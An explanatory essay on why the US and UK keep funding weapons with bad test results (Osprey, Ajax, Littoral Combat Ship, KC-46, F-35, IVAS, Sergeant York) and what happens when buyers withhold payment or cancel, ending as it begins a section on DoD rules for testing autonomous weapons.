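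Soldiers who tested the vehicle complained of hearing problems and swollen joints. In a December 2018 safety notice, the Army restricted the vehicle's use because of vibration and said it would eventually need a design change, but trials continued. The ministry halted them in late 2020, resumed them, and halted them again in June 2021. In December 2021, David King, the ministry's director of health and safety, reported that the Army had tacitly expected soldiers to endure such conditions. The ministry identified about 310 people who had worked on the vehicle, 17 of whom were still under specialist care for their hearing, some possibly for unrelated reasons.

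Clive Sheldon, a senior barrister, investigated why the warnings had taken so long to reach decision-makers. His review, published in June 2023, found that staff were reluctant to raise problems, that senior people were sometimes reluctant to listen, and that parts of the ministry had conflicting priorities. NAVAIR's review of the Osprey described a similar failure, in which engineers knew of a hazard but the people exposed to it did not. In both countries, rules on who should accept a risk helped little when information about the risk did not reach the right people.

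General Dynamics modified the vehicle, and in early November 2025 the government declared the first Ajax squadron ready for operations. Later that month, about 30 soldiers reported symptoms from noise and vibration after an exercise. The minister responsible said senior officials had assured him in writing that the vehicle was safe. The Army suspended training with Ajax, and investigations were still under way at the end of 2025.

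Britain acted more firmly than the United States in one respect. It stopped paying General Dynamics for more than two years, until March 2023, while the United States kept buying Ospreys at a low rate even when the fleet was grounded. But British troops did not yet depend on Ajax, just as the Marines did not yet depend on the Osprey in 2000, when the Pentagon also stopped flights and ordered a redesign. After the 2023 crash off Japan, when the Osprey was in daily use, the grounding lasted just over three months. The length of a pause seems to depend more on how much troops already rely on the system than on the wording of the safety rules.

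## Why funding continues

The Marines' dependence on the Osprey helps explain why Congress keeps paying for it. Congress's support for the Littoral Combat Ship is harder to explain. After testers had found the ships unreliable, Congress bought more of them than the Navy said it needed, and later kept the Navy from retiring some of them. Critics usually blame the career interests of the officials who run weapon programs, or the jobs that the programs bring to congressional districts. Economists have shown that a supplier may not believe a buyer's threat to cancel, because canceling would hurt the buyer too. The military says that a flawed weapon can still be worth having.

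### Careers and optimistic estimates

A military service is more likely to win money for a new weapon if it promises a low price and early delivery. GAO's *Defense Weapon Systems Acquisition* (1997) reported that careers in DOD depended more on moving programs through the process than on achieving good results. Overselling a program worked because DOD usually went on to start, fund and field it.

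The Navy's F/A-18E/F fighter shows how unrealistic assumptions can make a price estimate too low even when no one makes up a number. DOD estimated $44 million per aircraft, assuming it would buy 1,000 at 72 a year. But the Marines no longer planned to buy any, and Congress doubted that the country could afford 72 a year. Using more realistic quantities, GAO calculated $53 million, 20 percent more. Such assumptions add up, and GAO had warned in 1995 that DOD's five-year plan might exceed the available money by more than $150 billion.

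Thomas Christie, who worked in Pentagon acquisition for almost 50 years and directed DOT&E from 2001 to 2005, made the same complaint. In an essay in POGO's *Refusing to Misunderstand the Defense Acquisition Problem*, he argued that the rules were sound but officials did not follow them. They approved "low-balled" estimates and ignored independent ones, because money they did not commit immediately might go to another program. A typical program lasts through three to five administrations. By the time its problems become known, few of the people who made promises about it are still there, and Christie wrote that those who remain refuse to admit they were wrong. He told The Washington Times (2013) that he had sometimes gone along with his colleagues.

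These incentives explain why weak programs start and why a program office might play down a bad test. They explain less fully why funding continues afterward, because more senior officials and Congress make the final decision, and managers of other programs in the same service want the money.

### Jobs and the Littoral Combat Ship

The Littoral Combat Ship is a small, fast warship for coastal waters. In 2002, Admiral Vernon Clark, then head of the Navy, watched a Danish crew install a deck gun in under an hour, and afterward he wanted the new ship. It would carry interchangeable sets of equipment for hunting mines, submarines or small boats. According to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, the Navy first told Congress that each ship would cost no more than $220 million. The price rose to about $500 million. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary who supported the ship, said the people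 who had to build it had never believed the first figure.

By 2010 the Navy had two competing designs for the Littoral Combat Ship, from shipyards in Wisconsin and Alabama. Navy Secretary Ray Mabus asked his senior leaders whether they wanted the program to survive, and when they said yes, he proposed buying both designs. Robert Work, then under secretary of the Navy, recalled that Mabus expected this to win over both states' congressional delegations. Mabus says price was the main reason, and a Navy official estimated that long-term contracts with both companies would save $2.9 billion. The Navy agreed to buy 20 ships, although the two designs could not share parts or crews.

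Congress knew about the problems. Senator John McCain said at a hearing that the ship's story made him "ashamed and embarrassed". But Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama put the purchase into a last-minute budget bill. Senator Carl Levin of Michigan, a former critic, supported the plan and said it would help his region's economy. The Wisconsin yard is just across the border from Michigan.

The evidence against the ship then grew stronger. In 2012 Rear Admiral Sam Perez reported to the head of the Navy that the ship could fight only small, lightly armed boats. A fellow officer had warned Perez that the report could hurt his career, and Perez soon moved to posts that admirals do not usually want. The Navy's head at the time calls the idea that Perez was punished "nonsense". Studies showed the ship could not keep fighting after a missile hit it. In January 2016 DOT&E reported that "the ship is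 not reliable". Five of the ships broke down within ten months, and the Navy canceled the program's underwater mine-hunting vehicle after spending 15 years and more than $700 million on it.

Two defense secretaries tried to limit the purchase. In February 2014 Chuck Hagel cut the plan from 52 ships to 32, but that December he agreed to let the Navy build up to 52, some of them as a more heavily armed frigate version. DOT&E had told him that turning the ship into a frigate was not feasible, and the Navy later chose a different design for its frigate. Hagel's successor, Ash Carter, set a limit of 40 in December 2015. Mabus publicly opposed him and told Congress that the Navy needed all 52. Up to this point, Congress was funding a ship that the Navy wanted.

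That changed once the Navy wanted to stop buying the ships. The Center for Public Integrity's *Congress funds problematic weapons the Pentagon does not want* (2016) describes a spending bill, then headed for a Senate vote, that included about a third of a billion dollars for an extra ship. In 2017 the Navy asked for one more ship. Senator Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin wrote to President Trump that buying too few would cost hundreds of shipyard jobs, and 12 days later the administration added a second. Congress later funded others. The Navy ended up with 35 ships, three more than it said it needed, at an extra cost of more than $1.5 billion.

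In March 2022 the Navy announced it would retire nine of the ships early because they could not hunt submarines. Lawmakers from the states where the ships were based objected, and Congress let the Navy retire only four. The Navy had designed the class to last 25 years, but it retired the USS *Milwaukee* after about eight, according to Wisconsin Public Radio.

Jobs are therefore a good explanation for the last three ships and the blocked retirements, but they explain less about the first 32 ships, which Navy leaders wanted and defended.

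The same Wisconsin yard won the contract for the Navy's next frigate, the *Constellation* class. In November 2025 the Navy secretary cut the program from 20 ships to two after years of design problems. Navy officials then planned to spend $2.0 billion on other work for the yard and on training and keeping its workers, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The Navy has a military reason to keep a shipyard open, since it will need more ships, but the plan shows that a buyer can protect the jobs without buying the weapon.

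Congress has tried to keep jobs out of the funding debate until testing is over. Section 4652 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 1994, bars the use of federal money to help a contractor document a program's jobs by state or district before its testing is complete. Contractors can still do this with their own money, but job claims do not always save a program. According to the Peace Economy Project, Lockheed Martin and its partners claimed that the F-22 fighter supported 95,000 jobs in 44 states, but the Pentagon still ended the program at 187 aircraft.

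In April 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates cut back several programs, including the F-22. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *2010 Weapons Winners and Losers* examines the eight he wanted to terminate, six of which ended. The budget watchdog group concluded that jobs and champions in Congress helped a program survive, but that troubled programs attracted fewer champions. It also found that the administration's willingness to fight for the terminations mattered a great deal. With only two survivors, the comparison is suggestive at best.

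### Why suppliers discount a threat to cancel

The economist János Kornai noticed that state-owned firms in socialist economies kept making losses because they expected the government to cover them. Economists call this a "soft budget constraint". Most attributed it to political motives, such as a government's fear of unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that it can also arise when the lender cares only about profit.

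In their model, an entrepreneur asks a lender to fund a project. She knows whether the project is good or poor, but the lender does not. A good project needs one unit of money and pays off after one period. A poor project needs a second unit and a second period, and it returns nothing if the lender stops halfway. Suppose that a finished poor project returns 1.5 units after the lender's costs of supervising it. The lender's results are then:

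| Lender's choice on a poor project | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Refuse at the start | 0 |
| Pay one unit, then stop | −1 |
| Pay two units and finish | −0.5 |

A lender who could recognize the project as poor would refuse it. Once the first unit is spent, however, finishing is better than stopping, because one more unit brings back 1.5. Any such project that returns between one and two units is likewise worth finishing even though it was not worth starting.

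The entrepreneur can work this out in advance. She gains something from a finished project, such as a better reputation, but she would not apply if she expected the lender to stop the project. The lender would therefore like to promise never to pay the second unit. But once a project needs that unit, both do better if the lender breaks the promise, so she does not believe it, and she applies. The lender may keep lending anyway. If good projects return two units, it makes money on average as long as more than a third of the applicants have good ones.

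Dewatripont and Maskin found that splitting the funding between two lenders can solve the problem. The first lender then needs the second to pay for the second period and must give it part of the return. The first lender therefore has less reason to supervise the project carefully, which lowers the project's return. If the return falls from 1.5 to 0.9, nobody will pay to finish the project. An entrepreneur with a poor project expects this and does not seek funding. But good projects that take a long time also struggle to get funding.

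Dewatripont and Maskin's paper is about banks, but weapons purchases have the same structure. A contractor usually knows better than Congress how hard a weapon will be to build, and Congress learns this from the operational test only after it has spent much of the money. The worked example of buying before testing showed why a buyer then continues. In the paper's model, the supplier can also predict this before it bids, so it has less reason to hold back a weak proposal.

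Threatening to punish the supplier may not help either. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that a lender's threat of a legal penalty is hard to believe if the lender needs the entrepreneur to finish the project. The Navy had this problem with the Littoral Combat Ship. The builders treated much of the technical data as their own property, and only their employees could make certain repairs. The Navy's best chance to threaten them was in 2010, when it could still have rejected either design. Competition between the two designs had already lowered the price, but the Navy gave up much of its leverage by ordering ten ships of each.

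Congress votes on weapons money every year, but its approval is a weak check on continued funding because members whose districts build the weapon benefit when the program continues.

A small extension of the model suggests that a buyer will stop funding a project when the money would return more elsewhere. The lender in the model continues because the second unit of money returns 1.5. If budget cuts leave better projects short of money, and that unit would return 1.6 in one of them, the lender should stop.

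### When an imperfect weapon is worth having

Mabus's military argument for the Littoral Combat Ship was that the Navy needed more ships soon. The fleet was less than half the size it had been near the end of the Cold War, and China was building ships quickly. James Carafano of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defends buying new weapons despite past waste with an analogy: if a contractor fixes your roof and it leaks again, you still have to fix the roof. Testing can also lead to repairs, as it did for the T-45A trainer and the M1A2 tank.

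One way to check this argument is to look at what a service later does with the weapon. If the weapon is valuable, the service should pay to repair it, use it heavily and want to keep it. The Navy planned to fly the T-45A for decades, but it tried to retire Littoral Combat Ships after less than ten years and told ProPublica that the class lacks the "lethality or survivability needed in a high-end fight." This check relies on hindsight and is a little unfair to officials who planned for small boats in the Persian Gulf and later had to worry about China. But the Navy also had early warnings that the ship could not do the work officials had planned for it.

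### What the record of cancellations shows

The best statistical evidence comes from an Institute for Defense Analyses paper, *Influences on the Timing and Frequency of Cancellations and Truncations* (McNicol, 2017), which examined 312 major programs that entered full development between 1965 and 2009. The Pentagon canceled 58 of them, or 19 percent: 46 in development, 11 in low-rate production and only one in full-rate production.

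Much of this pattern follows from McNicol's definition of cancellation, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that buyers stop early or not at all. He generally counted a program as canceled only if it had produced nothing except test items. The quantities the Pentagon bought are better evidence. Among 162 completed programs, the median program delivered 100 percent of the number planned at the start of full development. Twenty-four, or about one in seven, delivered less than half, including the F-22 at 29 percent. So the Pentagon sometimes stops partway through production, but it usually buys what it planned.

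An earlier study with largely the same data compared cancellations with the budget. McNicol, Burns and Wu (2015), in *Evidence on the Effect of DoD Acquisition Policy and Process*, divided the years from 1970 to 2012 by the acquisition rules in force and by whether funding was falling sharply:

| Period of acquisition rules | Cancellations when funding fell sharply | Cancellations when funding was stable or rising |
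|---|---|---|
| 1970–1982 | – | 6 in 13 years |
| 1983–1989 | 9 in 4 years | 1 in 3 years |
| 1990–1993 | 13 in 4 years | – |
| 1994–2000 | – | 3 in 7 years |
| 2001–2012 | 11 in 4 years | 10 in 8 years |

The Pentagon canceled programs about four times as often when funding was falling sharply. Rule changes made no clear difference. A program's own performance mattered somewhat. The Pentagon canceled 20 percent of programs whose unit cost had grown by at least 50 percent, compared with 12 percent of the others. Both rates are probably too low, because cost figures were available for fewer than half of the canceled programs.

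The link with budgets fits the commitment explanation, because spending money elsewhere is worth more when money is scarce. It fits less well with the view that jobs decide most cases, since lawmakers presumably care at least as much about jobs when budgets are tight. Military judgment could explain part of the pattern, because the end of the Cold War made some weapons less necessary, but nine of the cancellations came in fiscal 1986 to 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell. The Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, later attributed one cancellation to a lack of money. According to a news story republished by CSBA, a defense think tank, she said that the Army had "sacrificed" its Ground Combat Vehicle to save other programs and that the vehicle's performance had nothing to do with the decision.

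Development delays, as well as tight budgets, can end a weapons program. GAO's 2026 assessment lists three programs that had ended or were likely to end, although planned spending on major weapons was rising: the *Constellation* frigate, the Army's M-10 Booker combat vehicle and a control system for GPS satellites. GAO attributes all three outcomes to long delays from development problems.

Neither of the Institute's studies included data on test results or jobs, so they cannot show whether a bad test makes cancellation more likely. To find out what protects a weapon, researchers would need to compare weapons with similarly bad test results. If jobs protect weapons, those with suppliers in many districts should survive even when the Pentagon has spent little on them. If commitment protects them, survival should depend on how much the Pentagon has already bought and whether it has an alternative.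 If military judgment protects them, the services should repair the surviving weapons and keep them. The effect of career incentives is harder to isolate because every program has them, but researchers could use programs that began with an independent cost estimate as a comparison.

On present evidence, commitment and the budget probably explain most of what happens after a bad test. Career incentives help explain why so many weak programs reach testing, and jobs matter most when a service wants to end a program that Congress wants to keep.

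### Reforms since 1970

In 1970 David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, promoted the principle of "fly before you buy", which Rodrigues later defended, and emphasized testing prototypes. Packard also introduced the formal milestones that programs still pass through. McNicol found that cost growth fell after Packard's reforms and stayed lower until the mid-1990s, but the cancellation rate did not change. Under the policy, officials had better information before they decided, but they could still proceed after a failure.

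In 1986, Packard chaired a presidential commission that again recommended building prototypes and starting operational tests early. On its advice, Congress created an under secretary to run acquisition. A more powerful official could now learn of a failed test sooner, but still had no duty to stop the program. GAO found in the 1990s that early production also continued.

Christie wrote that most later efforts to "streamline" acquisition simply reduced oversight, and that the Clinton administration eliminated some of the Pentagon's testing and engineering staff with Congress's consent. The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 restored those functions and called for independent cost assessments and competing prototypes. It also required termination of any program whose costs had grown far beyond the estimate unless the Secretary of Defense certified that it should continue, but it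 set no such rule for programs that failed their operational tests.

Christie predicted that officials would use the act's many loopholes, which he said Congress had included at the Pentagon's request. He wanted pass-or-fail criteria at every stage. A program that failed would face termination or a major restructuring, and the Pentagon could proceed with a waiver only if Congress approved it by law. His proposal would have changed what happens after a failed test more than any reform that Congress or the Pentagon adopted.

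J. Ronald Fox, a Harvard Business School professor and former Army official, found in his history *Defense Acquisition Reform, 1960–2009* (2011) that successive panels had diagnosed much the same problems and proposed much the same remedies. He thought reforms would keep disappointing unless they changed the incentives of the people in government and industry who had to carry them out.

The overhaul that began in 2025 is mainly about speed. The Pentagon's November 2025 strategy calls for test plans tailored to the size and type of each program, which could mean less wasted testing or easier tests. DOT&E's staff has been cut, so fewer outsiders can tell which. The strategy would also replace the formal "analysis of alternatives", in which officials compare a proposed weapon with other ways to do the same job. If the replacement is weaker, a buyer will know less about what else it could buy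 after a bad test, and its threat to cancel will be less believable. A December 2025 law could instead give buyers more alternatives, because it encourages competition and commercial products.

Defense programs have struggled to deliver quickly. GAO found in July 2026 that major programs needed just over 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. The middle tier is a route meant to take five years. Of 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology and another 11 started without identifying which technologies they depended on. GAO generally considers a technology mature once a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. The F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technology, reached full-rate production within five years.

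Under DOD policy, the middle tier is not for programs that focus mainly on developing technology, but programs do not need mature technology to start. GAO recommended that DOD either require mature technology at the start or develop the immature parts separately, and DOD agreed.

Immature technology also takes up time meant for testing. The Air Force has cut the planned flight tests of a new hypersonic cruise missile from seven to five, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*. Program officials said they had "effectively zero margin left" and might not finish even five if one failed badly. The Air Force hopes to start buying the missile in fiscal 2027, and program officials consider the first three flights critical to that decision. The Air Force also approved production of its T-7 trainer in April 2026, two years before it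 expects to finish most of the developmental testing.

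## When the buyer refuses, withholds payment or cancels

The Pentagon sometimes penalizes a supplier or gives up on a weapon. Its options, from least to most severe, are to withhold part of the price, refuse delivery, cut a product's funds and change suppliers, or cancel the program. The cases below differ in how much the failure cost the supplier and the government.

### Withholding payment: the KC-46 tanker

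The KC-46 is a Boeing 767 airliner converted into a tanker, which refuels other aircraft in flight. An operator near the cockpit watches the receiving aircraft on a three-dimensional camera display and steers a rigid tube called the boom into that aircraft's fuel receptacle. On older tankers, the operator looks through a window.

Boeing won the contract in February 2011. GAO's *KC-46 Tanker* (2022) describes the unusually strict terms. If development cost more than the target, the government would pay 60 percent of the excess until the price reached $4.9 billion, and Boeing would pay everything beyond that. The contract also fixed or capped the price of the production aircraft and required Boeing to correct any deficiencies at no extra cost to the government.

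Tests in 2017 and 2018 revealed critical deficiencies, meaning faults that could kill or injure someone or damage an aircraft. Sun glare could wash out the operator's display. The operator also had trouble judging depth, so the boom could strike the receiving aircraft without the operator noticing. Such strikes can scratch a stealth aircraft's coating and make it visible to radar. The boom was also too stiff for light aircraft such as the A-10, whose pilots had to use so much thrust to stay connected that the aircraft could lunge forward into the boom.

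The Air Force nevertheless accepted its first KC-46 in January 2019. It restricted some refueling and withheld 20 percent of the price of each aircraft, to be paid once Boeing fixed the faults, according to GAO's *KC-46 Tanker Modernization* (2019). But in April 2020, although the faults remained, it released $882 million withheld on 33 aircraft, or about $27 million each. Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Releases $882 Million for Boeing KC-46As Over COVID-19 Concerns* (2020) explains that officials wanted to give Boeing more cash during the pandemic.

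Withholding payment is a weak penalty if the supplier expects to get the money eventually, because the delay costs it only interest. At 5 percent a year, waiting for $882 million would have cost Boeing about $44 million annually. The price ceiling cost it far more. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Final KC-46 Tankers Under Original Contract With Boeing Ordered By USAF* that Boeing had lost over $8 billion on the tanker by January 2026.

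Boeing has to pay for a new vision system because the contract required a clear view in all lighting conditions. But the Air Force has to pay for the new boom, because it agreed to the stiffness that Boeing proposed, without fully testing the boom, when it approved low-rate production in 2016. In 2019 program officials expected the Air Force's share of the repair costs to exceed $300 million. Even so, the program's estimated total cost was then 17 percent lower than in 2011, so the contract protected the government's money fairly well.

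It did not produce quick repairs. In 2020 the Air Force expected to start fielding the new vision system in 2023. Defense One (2025) reported a delay to mid-2027, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Air Force now plans to start in early 2028. The Air Force has blamed some of the recent delay on certification by the Federal Aviation Administration. A supplier already losing money on a fixed-price contract also has a reason to look for the cheapest solution, which may not be the fastest.

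In February 2026, Air Force officials still counted three critical deficiencies, one in the boom and two in the vision system. GAO's *Aerial Refueling Tankers* (2026) also reports that units flying the KC-46 complained of inaccurate sensors, cracks in the airframe and electrical parts that often failed. In May the Air Force announced that it would use five early KC-46s for spare parts, according to Aviation Week's *KC-46 Recovery Plan Moves Vision System Upgrade To 2028* (2026).

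The Air Force kept ordering aircraft despite the defects. In November 2026 it bought the last 15 under the 2011 contract for $2.8 billion, which brought its total to 188, of which Boeing had delivered 116. The full-rate production decision GAO described in July 2026 still depended on fixing the vision system and the boom, so the Air Force has ordered every aircraft in the original program without those repairs.

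The Air Force accepts KC-46 tankers before their flaws are fixed mainly because the alternative is very old. The KC-46 is meant to replace part of the KC-135 fleet, which entered service in 1957. The Air Force still had 373 KC-135s in March 2026 and may have to fly some until 2050 or later. A KC-46 with a poor vision system can still refuel many aircraft, and the program office argues that accepting tankers while fixing them is the fastest and cheapest way to get a fully capable fleet.

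The Air Force also wants 75 more KC-46s, to keep a modern tanker in production while it studies what to buy next, but it has taken a firmer position on this purchase. General John Lamontagne, its vice chief of staff, told lawmakers in March 2026 that it would not complete the deal until Boeing had resolved some of the deficiencies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Contract for Extra KC-46s Until Deficiencies Are Fixed*. FlightGlobal reports that Congress has also limited new purchases until the Air Force has a plan to correct all of the critical deficiencies.

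At the price of the last 15 aircraft, 75 more would cost about $14 billion, roughly 16 times the withheld payments that the Air Force released in 2020. Future orders therefore give the Air Force much more leverage than withholding payments did, if Boeing believes the Air Force could do without the aircraft. Boeing has some reason to doubt that, because the Air Force has already dropped its plan to follow the KC-46 with a different tanker.

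### Refusing delivery: the F-35

In July 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s because their TR-3 software did not work properly. It withheld $7 million for each undelivered jet, according to Defense One (2024). With about 100 jets waiting, that came to roughly $700 million.

According to FlightGlobal, Lockheed Martin kept building F-35s at the full rate of 156 a year for all customers, so the queue grew by about three jets a week. Such a refusal becomes harder to maintain as parked jets accumulate and squadrons go without the aircraft they expected.

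Deliveries resumed in July 2024 on negotiated terms. Lockheed wrote a reduced version of the software that was stable enough for training flights, and the Pentagon agreed to accept the jets in stages, holding back about $5 million per jet until full combat capability was delivered. Andrew Hunter, the Air Force's acquisition chief, said, "We will not pay for that which we have not received." The first jets could be used for basic training and those delivered from late August for combat training, with full combat capability to follow in 2025.

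The amount withheld was small for a jet without combat capability. It was about 6 percent of the price of the Air Force version, which Reuters puts at $82.5 million on average, and about 5 percent for the more expensive Marine Corps and Navy versions. The amount probably reflects what Lockheed would agree to when the Pentagon needed the jets, rather than the value of the missing capability. If the Pentagon had thought a jet without that capability was worth 94 percent of the full price, it would have had little reason to insist on getting it.

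Because of the halt, the services received a more stable aircraft than they otherwise would have, but it was still not combat-ready at the end of September 2025. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was rewarding late work elsewhere in the program. It had paid contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in recent years to encourage on-time delivery, but GAO found that they could deliver a jet up to 60 days late and still earn part of the fee.

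### Cutting funds and changing supplier: the IVAS headset

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System, or IVAS, is a headset that Microsoft adapted from its HoloLens goggles for the Army. It combines night vision with a display that overlays maps, targets and other information on the soldier's view. Development began in 2018, and in 2021 the Army signed a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years for about 120,000 headsets.

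The Army held an operational test of the headset's first version in 2022. DOT&E reported that soldiers hit fewer targets, and took longer to engage them, than with their existing equipment. Some suffered headaches, eyestrain and nausea, and most of those affected had symptoms in under three hours. Because nausea puts a soldier in combat in danger, the headset had a safety problem as well as a performance problem.

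Within months, Congress refused the Army's request for $400 million to buy up to 6,900 more headsets in fiscal 2023, and instead let the Army spend $40 million on an improved design. The Army had bought only a few thousand headsets by then. Of the cases here, this is the most direct example of lawmakers approving less money because of a bad test result.

The Army still bought a second version, 1.1, and GAO found that the program never tested it operationally. A third version, 1.2, was supposed to be lighter on the head and better in low light, but it did not adequately solve either problem. In April 2025 the Army approved the transfer of Microsoft's contract to Anduril, a defense technology company. The Army later decided not to field any of the three versions and to start a new program, Soldier Borne Mission Command, which will use 400 of the latest headsets to guide its design.

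GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) treats the headset as an example of waste. The Army spent an estimated $1.8 billion on three efforts in eight years and had nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions, most of which will go into storage. GAO's figures imply that fielding those two versions cost about $1.3 billion, or roughly $130,000 per headset.

The Army paid for headsets it could not use, even though the production contract had a fixed price, as the tanker's did. The tanker contract protected the buyer better partly because it required a clear view in all lighting, so the Air Force could make Boeing replace a vision system that failed to provide one. The Pentagon's inspector general warned in April 2022 that the Army had not defined how much acceptance from soldiers would count as success. Without such a standard, it is hard to argue to a supplier that a headset soldiers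 dislike fails to meet the contract.

The Army had bought about 8 percent of the 120,000 headsets when it refused, so it lost far less than it would have by buying them all. Soldiers could keep using their existing night-vision equipment.

### Canceling: the Sergeant York gun

In the 1970s the Army wanted an armored anti-aircraft gun that could keep up with its tanks and protect them from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. To save time, Ford Aerospace built the Sergeant York largely from existing parts: the chassis of an old tank, a radar adapted from the F-16 fighter, and two 40-millimeter guns. The Army planned to buy 618 for more than $4 billion and ordered the first in 1982, before testing was complete.

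After poor results in early tests, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger delayed a further order and required more realistic tests, which took place in the spring of 1985. In one part, crews defended an armored force against aircraft in a mock battle, and in another they fired live ammunition at drones.

The Sergeant York was in some ways better than the Vulcan, the older gun it would replace. But DOT&E concluded that it did not protect the force effectively and broke down too often. Soviet helicopters had also acquired missiles with a range of about six kilometers, while the Sergeant York could reach only about four. A helicopter could destroy the tanks from outside the gun's range.

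The Army and Ford disputed the verdict, arguing that the gun met most of its specifications and that engineers could fix the remaining faults. They may well have been right, but the specifications dated from a time when helicopters had to come closer to attack. Critics, including Representative Denny Smith of Oregon, accused the testers of blowing up target drones by remote control to make the gun look better than it was. The Army answered that safety officers had destroyed only drones that the gun had already damaged. This dispute mattered less than it seemed, because even a perfect score against nearby drones would not have shown that the gun could hit helicopters at longer range.

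Weinberger canceled the Sergeant York on August 27, 1985, although the government had already spent about $1.8 billion on it and had 50 to 65 guns, depending on the count. He said the improvements the gun offered were "not worth the additional cost" of about $3 billion.

The cancellation had a military drawback as well as a financial one. The Army kept using the Vulcan and then bought the Avenger, a light vehicle that carries Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. The Avenger was cheaper but had much less armor than the canceled gun, which was supposed to accompany tanks.

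### Canceling: the Airborne Self-Protection Jammer

The Airborne Self-Protection Jammer was designed to be carried by fighter aircraft and confuse the radars of enemy missiles. The Navy and Air Force started the program together, but the Air Force withdrew in 1990. Congress distrusted the program and made further production depend on the jammer passing an operational test. In 1992 DOT&E found the jammer neither effective nor suitable, and the Navy ended the program that December. GAO puts the program's cost at $2 billion for 95 systems, or about $21 million each, including development.

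This arrangement was unusual because a bad result had a legal consequence. Other jammers of the period faced milder consequences. The Air Force, for example, bought all 65 units of one version of its ALQ-135 jammer for $256 million before any operational test. It installed 24 and deactivated them a year later because they performed poorly. For fiscal 1994, Congress required rigorous testing of all electronic combat systems before even low-rate production.

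The canceled jammer later went into use. After a missile shot down an American F-16 over Bosnia in June 1995, the military took some of the 95 jammers out of storage and fitted them to Marine Corps F/A-18 fighters flying there. The Navy also used them on its F-14D fighters, and Finland, Switzerland and South Korea bought the jammer for their own aircraft.

The Navy's later use of the jammers is weak evidence that the cancellation was a mistake, because the Navy already owned them and installing them cost little. A jammer can be better than what an aircraft carries now without justifying the price of several hundred more. The foreign sales are somewhat stronger evidence because those governments paid for new units, although they may have faced different threats or had fewer alternatives. Still, the later use suggests that "not effective" can be too blunt a verdict for a buyer choosing between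 imperfect devices.

### What separates these programs from the survivors

The Sergeant York, jammer and IVAS programs ended without the weapon the buyer had planned. The KC-46, F-35, V-22 Osprey and Littoral Combat Ship programs survived. The table compares all seven at the time the buyer had to respond to serious faults.

| Program | Share already bought | Substitute | Independent test result | Congress | Senior sponsor |
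|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergeant York, 1985 | About 10% | Older guns, missiles | Bad, public | Critical | Army; defense secretary opposed |
| Jammer, 1992 | Small | Older jammers | Bad, public | Required a pass | Navy, until the test |
| IVAS, 2022–2025 | About 8% | Existing night vision | Bad, public | Cut funds | Army, until 2025 |
| V-22, 2000–2001 | About 10% | None as capable | Mixed, public | Supportive | Marine Corps |
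| Littoral Combat Ship, 2016 | Half or more | Other ships, for some tasks | Bad, public | Supportive | Navy secretary |
| KC-46, 2019 | About 27% | Aging tankers | Incomplete | Supportive | Air Force |
| F-35, 2024 | About 26% | Older fighters | Mixed, heavily redacted | Supportive | All three services |

Lawmakers had criticized, restricted or cut all three of the programs that ended, and they kept funding the four that survived. But Congress was partly reacting to how the programs were doing. Members may turn against a program because they see that it is failing and that the military could manage without it, in which case those facts help explain both the opposition and the program's end.

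The share already bought also helps explain which programs ended. In the three that did, the buyer had bought no more than about a tenth of the planned total, while in three of the four that survived, it had bought a quarter or more. The fourth survivor was the V-22, even though the Marines had bought only about a tenth of the aircraft they wanted. A small share seems to make cancellation possible, but not necessarily likely.

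Unlike the Sergeant York, the V-22 had no good substitute and kept the support of the service that wanted it. But substitutes are hard to judge fairly in hindsight. The Army's old Vulcan was a poor defense against modern helicopters, and the KC-135, which may fly for another 25 years, is arguably a better substitute for the KC-46 than the Vulcan was for the Sergeant York. After each of the three terminations, troops could keep using what they had, at least for a while, without leaving a large gap.

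Bad test results do not distinguish the terminated programs from the others. All three terminated programs had bad results that were independent and public, but so did the Littoral Combat Ship, and DOT&E's finding on the V-22 was also public. Such a result may still be necessary to cancel a program for poor performance, because without one Weinberger and Congress would have had to rely on the Army's own account of how well the gun and the headset worked.

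Senior sponsorship is the least useful of the five points because it is nearly circular. A program whose sponsor gives up on it is, by definition, close to canceled. All seven programs also had powerful supporters at some stage. Two defense secretaries tried to limit the Littoral Combat Ship, but their opposition did not stop it.

In April 2026 the Space Force canceled OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites, after more than 13 years and $7 billion. It could upgrade its existing control system and keep the satellites running, though without some of their most advanced functions. The money already spent did not save OCX, which fits the view that a workable substitute matters more than past spending. The test is imperfect because the Space Force also doubted that OCX would ever deliver enough in time, and unfinished software is worth less to a buyer than a fleet of flawed aircraft.

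Seven cases can't prove much. Suppose that a trait had nothing to do with termination and that three of the seven programs had it by chance. There would still be a 1 in 35 chance that those three were the three terminated programs. With five such traits, the chance that at least one would match is about 13 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because these cases are well known, and anyone who fills in the table already knows which programs were terminated.

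## Safety rules for AI bought by the US government

Of the seven weapons compared, only the Airborne Self-Protection Jammer had to pass a test before the military could legally buy more of it. Few rules of that kind apply to AI. Most safety rules for AI are directives and memoranda that the executive branch wrote for itself, so officials can waive or replace them without asking Congress. The strictest rules also exclude much of the AI the military uses.

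### Autonomous weapons

The oldest of these rules is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version and was still in force in mid-2026. It applies mainly to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches an area for enemy tanks and attacks them on its own. Whichever purchasing route the Army takes, it must test the drone realistically during development and in operational tests. On paper, this requirement closes the gap that the middle tier leaves in the testing statutes. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the drone works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it, and that failures will be rare and limited. The drone must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it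 must break off the attack or ask the operator for input.

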